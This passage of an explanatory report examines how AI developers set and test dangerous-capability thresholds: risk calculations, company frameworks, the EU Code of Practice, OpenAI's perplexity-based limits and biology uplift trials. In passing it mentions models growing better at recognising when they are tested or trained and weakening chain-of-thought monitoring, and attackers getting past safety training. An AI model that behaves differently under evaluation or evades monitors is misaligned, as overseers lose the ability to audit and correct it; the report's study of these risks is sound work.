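where *p* is the annual chance without the model, *f* is the factor by which the model raises it, and *D* is the number of deaths if the attack happens. Here the result is 1/10,000 × (2 − 1) × 10,000, or one extra expected death per year. This is a fifth of what society tolerates, so the company may release the model.

The same formula gives the capability threshold. The extra deaths reach five per year when *f* is 6, so the company needs stronger safeguards once a model would make such an attack six times as likely. It then has to work out what such a model could do (perhaps guide a novice through most of the laboratory work) and find a test for that ability.

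Suppose each input could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For the model's effect, the error applies to the increase, *f* − 1, because a value of *f* below 1 would mean the model prevented attacks.

| Input (all invented) | Ten times lower | Original guess | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance without the model | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Factor by which the model raises it | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
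| Deaths if the attack happens | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Extra expected deaths per year** | **0.001** | **1** | **1,000** |

The highest result is a million times the lowest. Either extreme requires all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction, but a tenfold error in just one can change the decision by raising the result from one death to ten, twice the tolerance. If every input is too high or too low by a factor of ten, four of the eight possible combinations exceed the tolerance.

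The derived capability threshold changes too. If the chance of an attack without the model is really 1 in 1,000, the company needs safeguards once the model makes an attack 1.5 times as likely. If the chance is really 1 in 100,000, it doesn't need them until the model makes an attack 51 times as likely.

Even with perfect estimates, whether the model passes would depend on how society states its tolerance for risk. In this example, the average of one death per year comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a UK safety body considers a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people unacceptable. The model would fail by that standard, although it easily passes on expected deaths. Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

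Anyone making such a calculation has to state their assumptions, and a critic who thinks attacks are more likely can change that one number and see the effect. The calculation cannot settle whether to release a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss common risk tiers, similarly favours numbers because they connect a dangerous ability to the harm expected from it. It favours systematic qualitative modelling where numbers don't work.

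### Compared with what, and for whom

The baseline in the example was a world without the new model. Published thresholds often don't make clear what that world contains. Koessler and colleagues point out that it could be a world with no AI, one with only competitors' systems, or one that also has the company's own earlier models.

The fixed baselines that OpenAI and Google use guard against risk that rises in small steps. Suppose a company instead compared each new model with the best one already available, and added safeguards only if the new model made attackers at least 50% more successful. If each release raised their success by 20%, no model would ever reach the threshold, but after ten releases attackers would succeed more than six times as often as at the start.

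Jackson and colleagues find that most frameworks compare new models with existing AI, and warn that this could gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Amazon, for instance, counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and every public release adds to what is available. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

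Comparing a model with its rivals can be reasonable, because if attackers can already download an equally capable system, holding back another one prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. But each company's release then becomes part of the next company's baseline. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which every company allows for the systems it *expects* from competitors and behaves recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. A fixed baseline at least leaves a record of how far the total risk has risen.

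A threshold also needs to specify who is using the model. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber attack includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", but does not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of gap can lead companies to underestimate risk, because they may test a model without an expert attacker's help. Microsoft defines the user's skill more clearly. Its "High" level concerns people with low to medium skill, and its "Critical" level covers both low-skilled people who exploit major vulnerabilities and well-resourced experts who develop new strategies.

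Even when everyone agrees on the test, whether a model meets the threshold depends on who uses it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 1% to 4%, and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice becomes four times as likely to succeed, and the expert one and a half times as likely. The model would therefore meet a threshold of "twice as likely" only for the novice, although the expert gains 20 successful attacks per hundred attempts and the novice gains three.

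Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms for this reason. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The number of potential attackers also matters. A small gain for each of a million novices may do more damage than a large gain for a few hundred experts, so a developer needs a threat model for each group it is worried about.

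### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, looked for these and other omissions in twelve companies' frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

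Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting methods that at least one competitor had already written into its policy.

The study covers thresholds under "risk analysis and evaluation", the part with the lowest ceiling, at 39%. No company stated how likely a severe harm could be before it became unacceptable. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, largely because it describes the catastrophes it wants to prevent. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on measurable capability thresholds, often because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining them. No company showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within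 its stated limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) similarly criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how it defined its thresholds, which it describes as qualitative.

Some wording had become less precise. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and version 3.0 replaced them with the single sentence about "sufficient uplift". Its threshold for AI research had mentioned doubling the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to revise a poorly chosen number. But without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has learned something or lowered its standards.

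The scores describe 2025 documents, several of which companies have since replaced, and are little guide to what happens inside a company. A developer could score well for a precise threshold that it had set far too high, or badly despite careful work that it never published. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

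The ranking therefore matters less than the fact that the policies state no probability, which anyone can check by reading them. Unless a framework specifies how much risk is acceptable, outsiders cannot judge whether its capability thresholds are in the right place.

### Modelling the uncertainty

Jackson and colleagues want to supply those missing probabilities. They object to yes-or-no thresholds. They also think companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks and could miss steady improvement in ordinary ones, such as phishing, where attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money.

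They propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each point, or node, stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the likelihood of another. One node might stand for the quality of a model's malicious code, and an arrow could link it to a node for whether an attack succeeds. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, and those probabilities depend on the nodes that feed into it. Analysts take the probabilities from tests, records of past incidents and expert judgement.

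A two-node network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can write expert-level attack code, and an attack succeeds 20% of the time with such code and 5% without it. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If new tests raise the chance of expert-level code to 60%, the overall chance of success rises to 14%. A realistic network would have many more nodes, including ones for defenders and for the number of attackers, and software would update them all when new evidence arrived.

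Analysts could use such a network to find out which ability, if it suddenly improved, would do most to push the risk past a threshold, or which defence would reduce the risk most. They could also work backwards from a bad outcome to its most likely causes. Researchers use these networks in fields where disasters are rare and there are few records, such as ship collisions and chain reactions of accidents at chemical plants. Jackson and colleagues chose cyber attack as the AI risk to model partly because companies and governments have collected more data on it than on most other AI risks.

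The proposal has several weaknesses, most of which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Data on attacks that use AI is still scarce, experts disagree, and security companies' reports may exaggerate the threats their products address. Analysts would have to simplify heavily, for instance by treating a partly successful attack as a failure, and keep updating the network as attackers changed their methods. They would also struggle to check the results, because there is no record of intolerable AI disasters to compare them with.

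A network would have shown the full range of results in the earlier example instead of a single figure, and helped to identify which evidence to collect next. Narrowing the million-fold spread would have required better evidence about the inputs. Society would still have to decide what level of risk is intolerable.

### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

European rules now require some companies to put part of this reasoning in writing. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which prompted OpenAI to write its second framework, has a safety and security chapter that lists Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) as chairs and vice-chairs. The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but following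 it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

A company that signs must set "systemic risk tiers", explain why it chose them and describe how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and be in place before the company decides whether to release the model. The company also outlines the safeguards it would need for each tier. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add protections and assess the model again.

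The Code also requires a company to estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties. A vague tier makes this difficult, since nobody can sensibly predict when a model will provide "meaningful" help. METR (2025) has published a template for companies to adapt, based mainly on the Code, with a section for these estimates.

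Several of the rules address problems that Stelling and colleagues found. A company must record what it changes in its framework and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version. It must also review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model. But the requirement to set tiers in advance may be weaker than it sounds. A company must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the European Commission about the model under the AI Act, and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. If it notifies the Commission late in development, it may already know many of the model's test results before it has to confirm the framework.

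As CSET notes, companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that decision. Under the Code, the AI Office can ask whether a company has justified its tiers and kept to them, but two signatories could tolerate very different chances of the same disaster and both comply.

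## Using one general measure instead of a list

Setting thresholds on a single measure of a model's overall ability can catch dangers that a list of capabilities misses. Once a model passes a threshold, its developer has to take extra precautions, even if nobody has worked out what new things the model can do. Lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training as such a measure. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

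### Training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers to tell the US government about models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Computation is a convenient measure for regulators because developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know which rules will apply.

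Developers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the American threshold, would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> four years later, which is below even the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would need to know how quickly training methods were improving, and companies guard that information closely. Perplexity avoids this problem because it measures what the training achieved, however much computation the developer used.

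### How perplexity works

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, testers run the model over text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens with recorded probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>:

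log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

perplexity = *e*<sup>log-perplexity</sup>

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39, and the perplexity is *e*<sup>1.39</sup>, or about 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss", and developers try to reduce it when they train a model to predict text.

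OpenAI's scores come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026. They are log-perplexities on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. The last column is 1 divided by the perplexity, which is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

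| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Level below which new cyber and mathematical abilities appeared | 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

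Some textbooks and notes, such as *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, use base-2 logarithms. GPT-3.5's perplexity would then be 1.99 and GPT-4's 1.88, and the order of the models would stay the same.

Small differences per token compound over a long text. A model at 0.80 does better than GPT-4 by 0.11 per token. Over 100 tokens, roughly ten lines of code, that adds up to 11, and *e*<sup>11</sup> is about 60,000, so the better model assigns the correct passage about 60,000 times the probability that GPT-4 does.

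### What appeared as the score fell

Pachocki divides AI development into two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict a vast amount of text. In the second, the developer uses prompts, further training and other techniques to draw out particular abilities. Pachocki thinks the underlying abilities come from pretraining, and that perplexity is the best guide to how far pretraining has progressed. He also has a practical reason for preferring it. Models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 era by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout that period.

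GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI built its later reasoning models by developing that ability. Pachocki says "transformative capabilities" in cyber security and mathematics appeared below 0.8. He uses "transformative" far more loosely than Karnofsky did, since neither ability has yet changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

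The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year. After the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions suddenly arrived one after another in a single thread on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, but says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a blunter remark by Yudkowsky: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who criticised OpenAI for dropping persuasion from its list.)

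This is a serious weakness in a threshold. A limit at 0.70 isn't tied to any particular harm, so a model could reach it long before or long after a dangerous ability appears. Pachocki also matched the scores to the abilities after both were known, so his account does not show that anyone could have used perplexity to predict an ability. But if nobody can say which abilities are coming, a list of named capabilities is likely to miss some of them, while a general measure can at least prompt a developer to stop and check for new ones.

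### The proposal for common limits

In the same essay, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to become less reliable, partly because models will get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

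He worries that progress in pretraining could soon outpace this safety work. According to the Free Press Journal, he thinks AI systems doing research could rapidly produce many fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". Simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, and AI might find many of them quickly. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not enough to keep up with these advances. OpenAI's scores had already begun to improve much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

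Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, put the idea more broadly in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want limits even on a perfectly aligned system, because people might not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

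Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the earliest threshold, they would focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

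Altman and Brockman base their case for shared rules on competition between developers. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. They say the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. If every developer had to meet the same conditions, a cautious company would lose less by waiting.

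The proposal does not yet contain a limit that anyone could apply. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no first limit and no date. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that he also did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman did not supply these details. They say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but do not suggest which institution would decide.

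Perplexity is also hard to use for limits set "relative to people", because it measures how well a model predicts a text without reference to human performance. No one can tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model is slightly or vastly more capable than a human expert. Relating scores to human performance would presumably require testing particular abilities, which would bring back many of the difficulties that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

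*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on Altman and Brockman's article, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes a limit that can rise whenever the people who set it become more confident. But Altman and Brockman also ask developers to prove something before they proceed. If an outside body chose the conditions and checked the proof, a movable limit could still stop a company that had not met them. No outside body has that job, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to Pachocki's plan.

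### Abilities that appear after pretraining

Perplexity covers only the first of Pachocki's two stages. He acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's models improved mostly in this way for years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score on OpenAI's graph.

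GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are far apart on harder tests. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions written so that a web search is little help, GPT-4 scored 39% and GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, also grew steeply over this period. If regulators in 2023 had set a limit just below GPT-4's log-perplexity, GPT-5.2 might not have received extra scrutiny.

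Pachocki could answer that GPT-4 already had much of this ability in latent form and that OpenAI later learned how to draw it out, which is consistent with his account of chain-of-thought reasoning. Perplexity would then measure a model's potential. For safety, though, it matters a great deal when someone draws out that potential. A model that seemed harmless at release could become dangerous years later, when its developer or an attacker applied a new training method to it, and its perplexity score would not reflect the change.

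A strict limit could also change what companies work on. A developer that had reached the lowest permitted score could put its money into reasoning, tools and other improvements that perplexity does not measure. Pachocki and Altman both want to combine perplexity with other measurements. This would help, but those measurements are mostly tests of particular capabilities, so the general standard would again include a list.

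Mowshowitz sees pretraining improving again in the most recent part of the graph, starting with GPT-5.3. He sees a huge gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. If this continues, perplexity may be more informative over the next few years than it was between 2023 and late 2025.

### Comparing laboratories

A shared limit requires scores that can be compared across companies, but Microsoft's AI chief says laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. One reason is that laboratories use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction that uses the total loss over a text, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the log-perplexity.

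Without this correction, two models that predict equally well can get different scores. Suppose models A and B each have a total loss of 800 on the same file. Model A's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.80. Model B's tokenizer splits it into 900 longer tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.89. On OpenAI's scale, model B would look only a little better than GPT-4, while model A would have reached the level where new cyber abilities appeared. Dividing both totals by the same number of tokens removes the difference.

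The choice of text is harder to correct for. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of material. A model trained heavily on computer code will do well on a test made of code, even if another company's model is better at biology. OpenAI tests on private code, so a rival could not use the same test without OpenAI's help. If OpenAI shared the code, it could end up in a rival's training data and raise that rival's score without any real gain in ability. Pachocki believes developers can find ways to compare models fairly once they agree to be open about their scores.

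Code is also an odd basis for judging every kind of risk. Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. A good score on code may well indicate strong cyber skills, but it is weaker evidence that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

Even on identical text, the model with the better perplexity may be wrong more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better score only if its accuracy has risen enough to justify the confidence. Suppose there are always two possible next tokens. An older model ranks the correct one first 80% of the time, and always gives its top token a probability of 80%. A newer model ranks the correct one first 85% of the time, but always gives its top token 99%. The older model's log-perplexity is 0.50 and the newer one's is 0.70.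 The newer model is right more often but scores worse, because log-perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily. This may matter less for models fresh from pretraining, since pretraining also penalises overconfidence.

### The floor and the shape of the curve

No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is arbitrary, such as a variable name that a programmer chose on a whim. The lowest achievable log-perplexity is therefore above zero, and nobody knows what it is for OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach this minimum, even though each small improvement in the score may correspond to a larger gain in intelligence.

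That makes it hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be. A model whose loss fell from 0.80 to 0.70 would have removed half of the removable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.40. Even a regulator who knew the floor would need to know how much ability each step brought. Limits at equal intervals, such as 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, could therefore allow much bigger jumps in ability near the end than at the start.

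The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve OpenAI has published is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it is correct but considers it possible. He adds that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test data. If Ord is right, the curve is weaker evidence that progress accelerated in 2026.

Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits code into fewer, longer tokens, as model B's does in the example above, later models would look worse than they are, and some of the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could be an illusion. That change alone would not explain the sharp improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards, though another change to the tokenizer or the test could.

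### Publishing scores before agreeing on limits

Several people who study AI risk welcomed the figures despite these problems. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and to base limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that it was exactly the right metric, but thought it much better than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

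Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He wants Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their scores, even if outsiders cannot yet compare one company with another. At first, he most wants to see how the score changes between successive models in the same family. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for limits on the rate of AI progress, but Anthropic prefers evaluations of capabilities. Mowshowitz complains that the company has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

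Tracking each family separately avoids the worst comparison problems. For example, a developer could commit to a full new round of safety tests whenever its log-perplexity fell by 0.02, measured on the same text with a corrected token count each time. On OpenAI's scale, that would mean two rounds between 0.80 and 0.76, before the company began to see its run of mathematical results. No one would need to know where the floor is or what a score of 0.70 means for society. Improvements made after pretraining would still need separate tests.

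## Testing a model against the threshold: biology

Lower perplexity can show that a model has improved, but only tests in a particular field can show whether it has reached the threshold there. Biology tests have ranged from automated question sets to an eight-week laboratory trial, and companies have had to interpret the results.

### From quick comparisons to trials with people

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of test that the Forum's member companies use or are developing. The tests differ greatly in cost, so a developer usually starts with the cheapest and runs the others only if doubt remains.

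A **relative capability assessment** compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. Testers give both models the same automated questions, which takes a few days. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology, and the old one needed no special safeguards, the new one doesn't need them either. Anthropic published a report on its testing, *System Card* (2026), with Claude Opus 4.8. The report concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5.

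This comparison is less useful for a model that outperforms all earlier ones. It is also less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain in score may reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability.

A **bottleneck assessment** tests a model on the steps where would-be attackers now fail, such as the laboratory troubleshooting in OpenAI's threat model. The non-profit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it. If a model does much worse than experts at an essential step, that step probably remains an obstacle.

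Bottleneck assessments take from a few days to a couple of weeks. They depend on experts having identified the right obstacle. They also usually cover one model at a time, but an attacker could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at carrying them out.

In a **threat simulation**, people or models work through a large part of an attack in a harmless form. Researchers might ask novices to complete a series of laboratory tasks, with and without a model, and compare their success. Because the simulation covers many steps, researchers don't have to guess in advance which is hardest. The Frontier Model Forum considers this the most direct measure of risk widely available, but too expensive to repeat for every model. It suggests periodic trials, which can also help developers interpret cheaper tests. Even a good simulation removes some obstacles a real attacker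 would face, because the organisers provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal.

Anthropic ran a smaller trial that tested only planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Written plans are easier to assess than laboratory work, but someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out.

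Most of the cheaper tests can rule a danger out but cannot establish that it exists. A model that fails basic biology questions is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but one that answers them may still be harmless. In a call for grant proposals that closed in 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for tests hard enough that a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Until such tests exist, a developer whose model passes every available test can neither rule the danger out nor confirm it.

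### Why a low score may mean little

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability, or because it refuses to answer, misunderstands the prompt, or has too little time or the wrong tools. **Elicitation** means using tools, prompts or further training to get the best performance a model can give. Without it, testers may mistake a fault in their method for a limit on what the model can do.

How testers score refusals can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and correctly answers 60 of the other 80. Its score is 60% if testers count refusals as wrong, 75% if they leave them out, and 80% if they count them as right. If the threshold is 80%, the model reaches it only when refusals count as right.

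OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model it launched in October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Rosalind has the same weights, or internal parameters, as the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI lets it answer more questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Since the weights are the same, most or all of the 15-point gap must come from the difference in refusals.

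OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability on that test is 80%. Rosalind scores just below it under ordinary scoring, but reaches 85.0% when OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. This probably overstates the model's ability, since it might have answered some of those questions wrong, but it reduces the risk of missing a dangerous capability.

Testing a version with fewer safeguards shows more directly what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions for testing, because attackers can often get past a model's safety training. It also recommends matching the testers' effort to what a realistic attacker could manage.

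A model sometimes has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. A trained biologist might think of the right hint, but a novice probably would not, so a model can be more dangerous when an expert uses it than its unaided score suggests.

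Because elicitation keeps improving after release, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave a margin below the threshold or treat test results as valid for a limited time.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

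The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success in the LLM group would have made the rates almost equal.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

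The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, under the assumptions of their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true factor lies in that range. A factor below 1 would mean that access reduced the chance of success. They put the probability that access helped at 85.5%.

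The conclusion a developer can draw from this result depends on its threshold. If the threshold is making novices five times as likely to succeed, these models are very probably below it. If the threshold is making them twice as likely, the developer cannot tell whether the models reached it, because 2 lies inside the interval. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore not evidence that the models gave no help.

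The estimate also applies to a single task, and an attack has many steps. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, success at all five would become almost six times as likely. The trial does not show gains compounding like this. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. But the trial left out some parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

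### Why the models helped so little

The participants used the leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available only on the 28th day. The models already did well on written tests, so their small effect in the laboratory needs explaining.

Perhaps novices could not get the best out of the models. Hindustan Times reports that novices using LLMs scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Somebody who knows little biology may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

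The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and the think tank RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They focused on the step in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which can be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the LLM group appeared to have passed this step but only 12 completed the DNA assembly task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped the rest.

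The notebooks suggest otherwise. Many of the 56 requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so as many as 41% of those who could have succeeded did, about twice the apparent rate of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose badly might still have failed in the laboratory, but they also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. The 2025 trial therefore offers little reassurance about newer models, and repeating it with them might show more uplift.

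### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial. A company cannot easily delay every release that long, so it has to decide what to do when faster tests are inconclusive.

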